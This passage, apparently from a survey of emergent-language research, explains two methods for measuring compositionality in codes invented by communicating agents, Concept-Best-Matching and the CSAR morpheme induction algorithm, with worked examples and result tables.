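A less ambitious approach is to take the concepts as given and search only for the units of the code that express them. In *Concept-Best-Matching*, Carmeli, Belinkov and Meir (2024) count how often each symbol occurs in messages about each concept, such as "red" or "triangle". They then pair symbols with concepts one-to-one so that the total count is as high as possible. To get the score, they divide this total by a sum over all messages, in which each message contributes its number of symbols or its number of concepts, whichever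 is larger.

In the compositional code for our four objects, every symbol occurs twice with its concept, so the total is 8 out of 8 and the score is 1. In the parity code, "c" and "d" match circle and square twice each, but "a" and "b" each occur once with blue and once with red. The best total is 6, for a score of 0.75. The constant code still gets 0.5, so low scores in small worlds need to be compared with a baseline.

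Carmeli and colleagues tested the method on games in which the sender describes what several target objects have in common. The table shows their results for synthetic objects with 50 concepts. The agents' symbols were either one-hot or binary vectors.

| Concepts per description, type of symbol | Accuracy | Topographic similarity | Best-match score | Concepts without a symbol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
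| One, one-hot | 0.86 | 0.45 | 0.38 | 55% |
| One, binary | 0.92 | 0.07 | 0.73 | 0% |
| Four, one-hot | 0.63 | 0.33 | 0.24 | 28% |
| Four, binary | 0.77 | 0.14 | 0.23 | 0% |

The measures disagree most in the first two rows. The one-hot agents had only 18 symbols for 50 concepts, yet their topographic similarity was far higher than the binary agents', who used 50 symbols. But the agents in both rows used a separate symbol for each whole message, so their best-match score measures how well the vocabulary covers the concepts. Only the last two rows test whether the agents combine symbols, and there the scores are low and nearly equal.

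The method's main advantage is the dictionary it produces, which shows where a code goes wrong, such as when one symbol covers several concepts or some symbols are superfluous. The method also ignores word order, so the free-order code from the earlier table scores 1. But one-to-one matching penalizes synonyms and can't represent a symbol whose meaning depends on its position. The method also assumes that every unit of meaning is a single symbol.

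### Finding units longer than one symbol

Boldt and Mortensen (2025), in *Morpheme Induction for Emergent Language*, drop that last assumption. A morpheme is the smallest piece of language that has a meaning, like "re-" or "fire". Their algorithm, CSAR, calculates the mutual information between the presence of each sequence of symbols in the messages and the presence of each set of concepts, then selects the pair with the highest value. It removes that pair wherever it occurs and repeats the process with what is left. Because it never revises a choice, an early mistake can lead to others.

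Nobody knows the true morphemes of an emergent code, so Boldt and Mortensen checked the algorithm on artificial languages, where it recovered the morphemes better than methods from machine translation. It did worst with little data, with overlapping sequences and with morphemes that expressed several concepts at once. On English image captions, it paired "stop sign" with stop signs and "skier" with a person and skis, but its less certain pairings included "bride" with a dining table and a tie.

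They then analysed codes from five signalling games. Each morpheme should express one concept in a code that is compositional in the simplest sense, but several in a holistic code. The average was between 1.01 and 1.55 concepts per morpheme, which they take as a sign of some compositionality.

| Game | Morphemes found | Symbols per morpheme | Concepts per morpheme | Topographic similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
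| Four attributes with four values | 223 | 3.07 | 1.37 | 0.35 |
| Eight yes-or-no attributes | 156 | 2.08 | 1.55 | 0.39 |
| Images, one target | 1,124 | 1.76 | 1.01 | 0.04 |
| Images, set of targets | 396 | 1.54 | 1.38 | 0.15 |
| Images, general concept | 351 | 1.89 | 1.43 | 0.17 |

Boldt and Mortensen see no obvious correlation between topographic similarity and the number of concepts per morpheme. If anything, codes with higher topographic similarity tend to have more concepts per morpheme (the correlation is 0.78), which is the opposite of what we would expect. Boldt and Mortensen say that five codes from different games are too few to establish either conclusion.

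The size of the meanings can also be misleading, because it can look ideal even when a concept has many forms. In the game with one target image, nearly every morpheme expresses a single concept, but the algorithm found 1,124 morphemes, and the variety of forms for a typical concept was equivalent to about eight equally common synonyms. In the first game, it found 223 morphemes for only 16 attribute values. Some of these morphemes may be real synonyms, and others may be fragments that the algorithm failed to analyse.

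The number of symbols per morpheme was above 1.5 in all five games, so single symbols often aren't the units of meaning. Positional disentanglement and concept best matching both assume they are.

CSAR finds the units of the message, but it needs a list of concepts to match them with. In the parity code, it would pair "c" with circle and "d" with square. Once it had removed those pairs, "a" and "b" would have no mutual information with blue or red. If the researcher added "even" and "odd" to the list of concepts, the algorithm could find meanings for "a" and "b".
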